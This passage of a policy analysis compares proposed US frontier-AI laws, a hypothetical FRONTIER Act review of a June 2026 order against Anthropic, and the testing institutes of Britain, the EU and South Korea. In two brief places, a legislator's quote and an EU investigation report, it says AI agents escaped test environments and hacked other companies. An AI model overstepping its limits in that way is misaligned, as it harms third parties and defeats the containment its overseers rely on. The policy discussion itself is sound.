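House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but the full House had not voted on any of them by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### The proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

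| Proposal | Who tests | Control over release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private assessors | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Put forward by Trahan; Obernolte has not signed on |
| MONITOR Act | Private assessors | No release without approval | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

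The MONITOR Act is a licensing law. The SAFE AI Act would give the most power to the institute itself by letting CAISI make binding rules for developers. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

Supporters argue that the alternative is to trust the companies. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that "no industry gets to police itself" and pointed out that AI models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, stressed clear rules and "an outside set of eyes". In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other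 groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

Opinion in the Senate has also moved. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, though their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), Cantwell, a sponsor of the voluntary Senate bill in February, published a framework in October that included a federal role in testing.

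Developers may want a law for the opposite reason, to limit what the government can do to them. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. After the events of June, the company had an interest in restricting the government's powers.

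The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress under Democratic control. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. At the current pace, developers could release several generations of models before regular testing began.

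### The June suspension under the FRONTIER Act

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force on 12 June 2026, when Lutnick ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he would have had to decide that the models posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have replied that attackers could get the same help from other models on sale, because the weapons part of the definition covers only assistance "that is not publicly available".

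Lutnick could still have acted that afternoon. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the Secretary may skip advance notice by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. But Lutnick would have had to describe the danger in the order, along with the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would satisfy the department. Anthropic says officials gave it no details of the threat before demanding that it withdraw the models. Congress would have received a copy of the order by 15 June.

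The appeal would probably have come too late to help:

- Anthropic would have had 10 days to ask for a hearing.
- The department would have had 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide.
- The order would have lapsed seven days after that decision, or 45 days after it began if that was sooner, unless Lutnick replaced it with a final order.
- A final order would have lasted 90 days, and Lutnick could have renewed it after making a new finding.

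Under the bill, even if Anthropic had applied on the first day, the department could have waited until 12 July to decide, whereas the real export controls ended on 30 June. No court could have reviewed the suspension, except on constitutional grounds, until Lutnick issued a final order. Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech filed a lawsuit 11 days after the letter, and the bill would have kept that challenge out of court.

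The department would also have heard the appeal against its own order, though it would have had to show Anthropic its evidence and prove its case. The bill would require the department to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might never have seen the text of an 18-day suspension.

However, the bill would make it harder for the government to avoid these rules. No federal official, including the President, could use another law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official tried. The government could still send an export-control letter for a different reason, such as suspected Chinese access to a model, and a court might then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

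The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the Secretary limit an emergency order to certain people or to "particular purposes or uses". The Secretary could therefore stop a model from helping with hacking but leave it available for chemistry or translation, which a full suspension would also block.

An order could also depend on specified safeguards, so the Secretary could keep a model off the market until its developer installed a stricter filter. Anthropic installed one in June, but an order under the bill would come with written reasons. Only the developer would have a right to the hearing, so a programmer whose harmless requests the filter blocked would still have to rely on the company to object. The bill is more lenient about the government's own use of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, an exclusion that would probably cover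 most military uses.

### Why Britain has no AISI act

Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said the government would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law and make AISI an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. The government had done neither by December 2026.

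Ministers' answers to MPs show that they now think a special law is largely unnecessary, because existing regulators can oversee most AI where it is used and developers already cooperate with AISI voluntarily. AISI's quick test of Mythos supports the claim that developers cooperate.

The argument for regulating AI at the point of use works well for a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan, because the bank already answers to a regulator. But no regulator supervises a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital's regulator has no obvious way to examine an unreleased model. Testing the model before release is more useful in that case, and AISI can do this only while companies agree.

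Supporters of a statute disagree about how much power AISI needs. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants officials to be able to block a release. Parliament could instead require developers to give AISI early access and answer its questions, and leave decisions about release to ministers or to a later law. In 2024, most of the leading developers reportedly failed to provide the access AISI had asked for, and a legal duty would deal with that problem. It would also let the institute press a company on an unwelcome finding without fearing that the company would withhold its next model from testing.

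A legal duty to cooperate might lead companies to do less than they do now, because their lawyers might advise against going beyond the legal minimum. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards and met its staff about once a week, which an ordinary legal power to demand information would not guarantee. Britain also has limited leverage over developers based in the United States, because a company that disliked the rules could delay its product in Britain.

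An act would protect the topics AISI studies as well as its access. If Parliament had made studying bias one of AISI's duties in 2023, Kyle could not have dropped it with an announcement. But Parliament might also have left something important off the list, such as AI that speeds up the development of its successors, the main subject of the directors' warning in November 2026. A broad duty to study serious risks, with priorities that ministers publish and defend every year, would mostly avoid that problem.

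### Europe and South Korea

The EU AI Office is the clearest example of a tester with legal powers. It belongs to the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can:

- evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or when the model may pose a risk across the EU;
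- demand access for the evaluation, including to source code;
- order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer that refuses access to its model can also face a fine. But the AI Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so it is not a licensing law like the MONITOR Act. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

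The European Parliament can question the commissioner responsible for the AI Office, and it approves the EU's budget together with the member states' governments. It can also dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, though it would probably not do so over one badly run evaluation. The Commission must report to the Parliament by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has the powers it needs. Voters cannot remove the Commission directly, so a legal basis only partly answers the complaint about democratic accountability.

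The Commission's new powers may soon face a serious test. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can't act on some of the most alarming incidents of 2026. AISI has no enforcement powers, but it can study and publicise such incidents without first settling whether the exemption applies.

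South Korea has given its institute a legal basis without making it a regulator. The AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026, lets the science minister run an AI safety institute. The institute analyses risks, studies policy, develops evaluation methods and standards, and cooperates with other countries. The act also places safety duties on developers of very large models, but they answer for these to the minister rather than the institute, and the minister can investigate and order corrections.

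This arrangement separates the testers from the official who enforces the rules, so a law does not have to turn an institute into a regulator. But the act only permits the minister to run the institute, so a minister could let it close. The maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, would be a small expense for a large developer.

### Would a law make the institutes accountable?

A law can require an institute to report to legislators, but its drafters have to choose carefully what the report must cover. The annual report under the AI Security and Innovation Act would cover the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and America's position against its rivals. It would not have to include how many models the centre tested before release, how many warnings developers acted on, or whether anyone had stopped the centre from publishing. Congress learned of the June 2026 order to stop publishing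 from a newspaper, and under this bill it could have learned of another such order the same way. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Secretary three days to notify Congress of an emergency order, and a similar rule would work equally well for an order to suppress a report.

The act could not guarantee enough money either. Congress would still have to provide the $20 million each year.

Appeals matter most under a licensing law, because a refusal can stand until the developer gets it overturned. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, expires unless the Secretary acts again, so officials have to keep justifying it. The MONITOR Act would therefore need a faster and more independent appeal than the one in the FRONTIER Act.

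The AI Security and Innovation Act would expire five years after it became law. Congress would then have to decide whether the centre was still useful, and could change its duties based on experience, which suits a field that changes as fast as AI. But an expiry date also lets opponents close the centre by blocking a vote, and the risk of closure may lead specialists to choose jobs in industry instead. Congress could set an early expiry date for emergency powers and a later one for the testing body, because it is easier to renew an unused power than to replace staff who have left.

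**Deadlines for testing.** A licensing law also needs a rule for tests that run late. Without one, an understaffed institute could hold up a model for months, and an official could use delay to avoid refusing it openly. Legislators could let the developer release the model if the institute missed a deadline, but the testing requirement would then depend on the institute's capacity to finish on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about one proposed system of compulsory testing, which "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

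A short deadline could also fail in the cases that matter most, because the models that look most dangerous need the longest testing. If developers could release a model after 30 days, the most dangerous ones could go on sale while experts were still examining them.

Legislators could reduce that risk by letting the institute extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, if it gave written reasons to the developer and a legislative committee. After that, a named minister would have to allow or refuse the release, so the developer would get an answer and voters would know who had made the decision.
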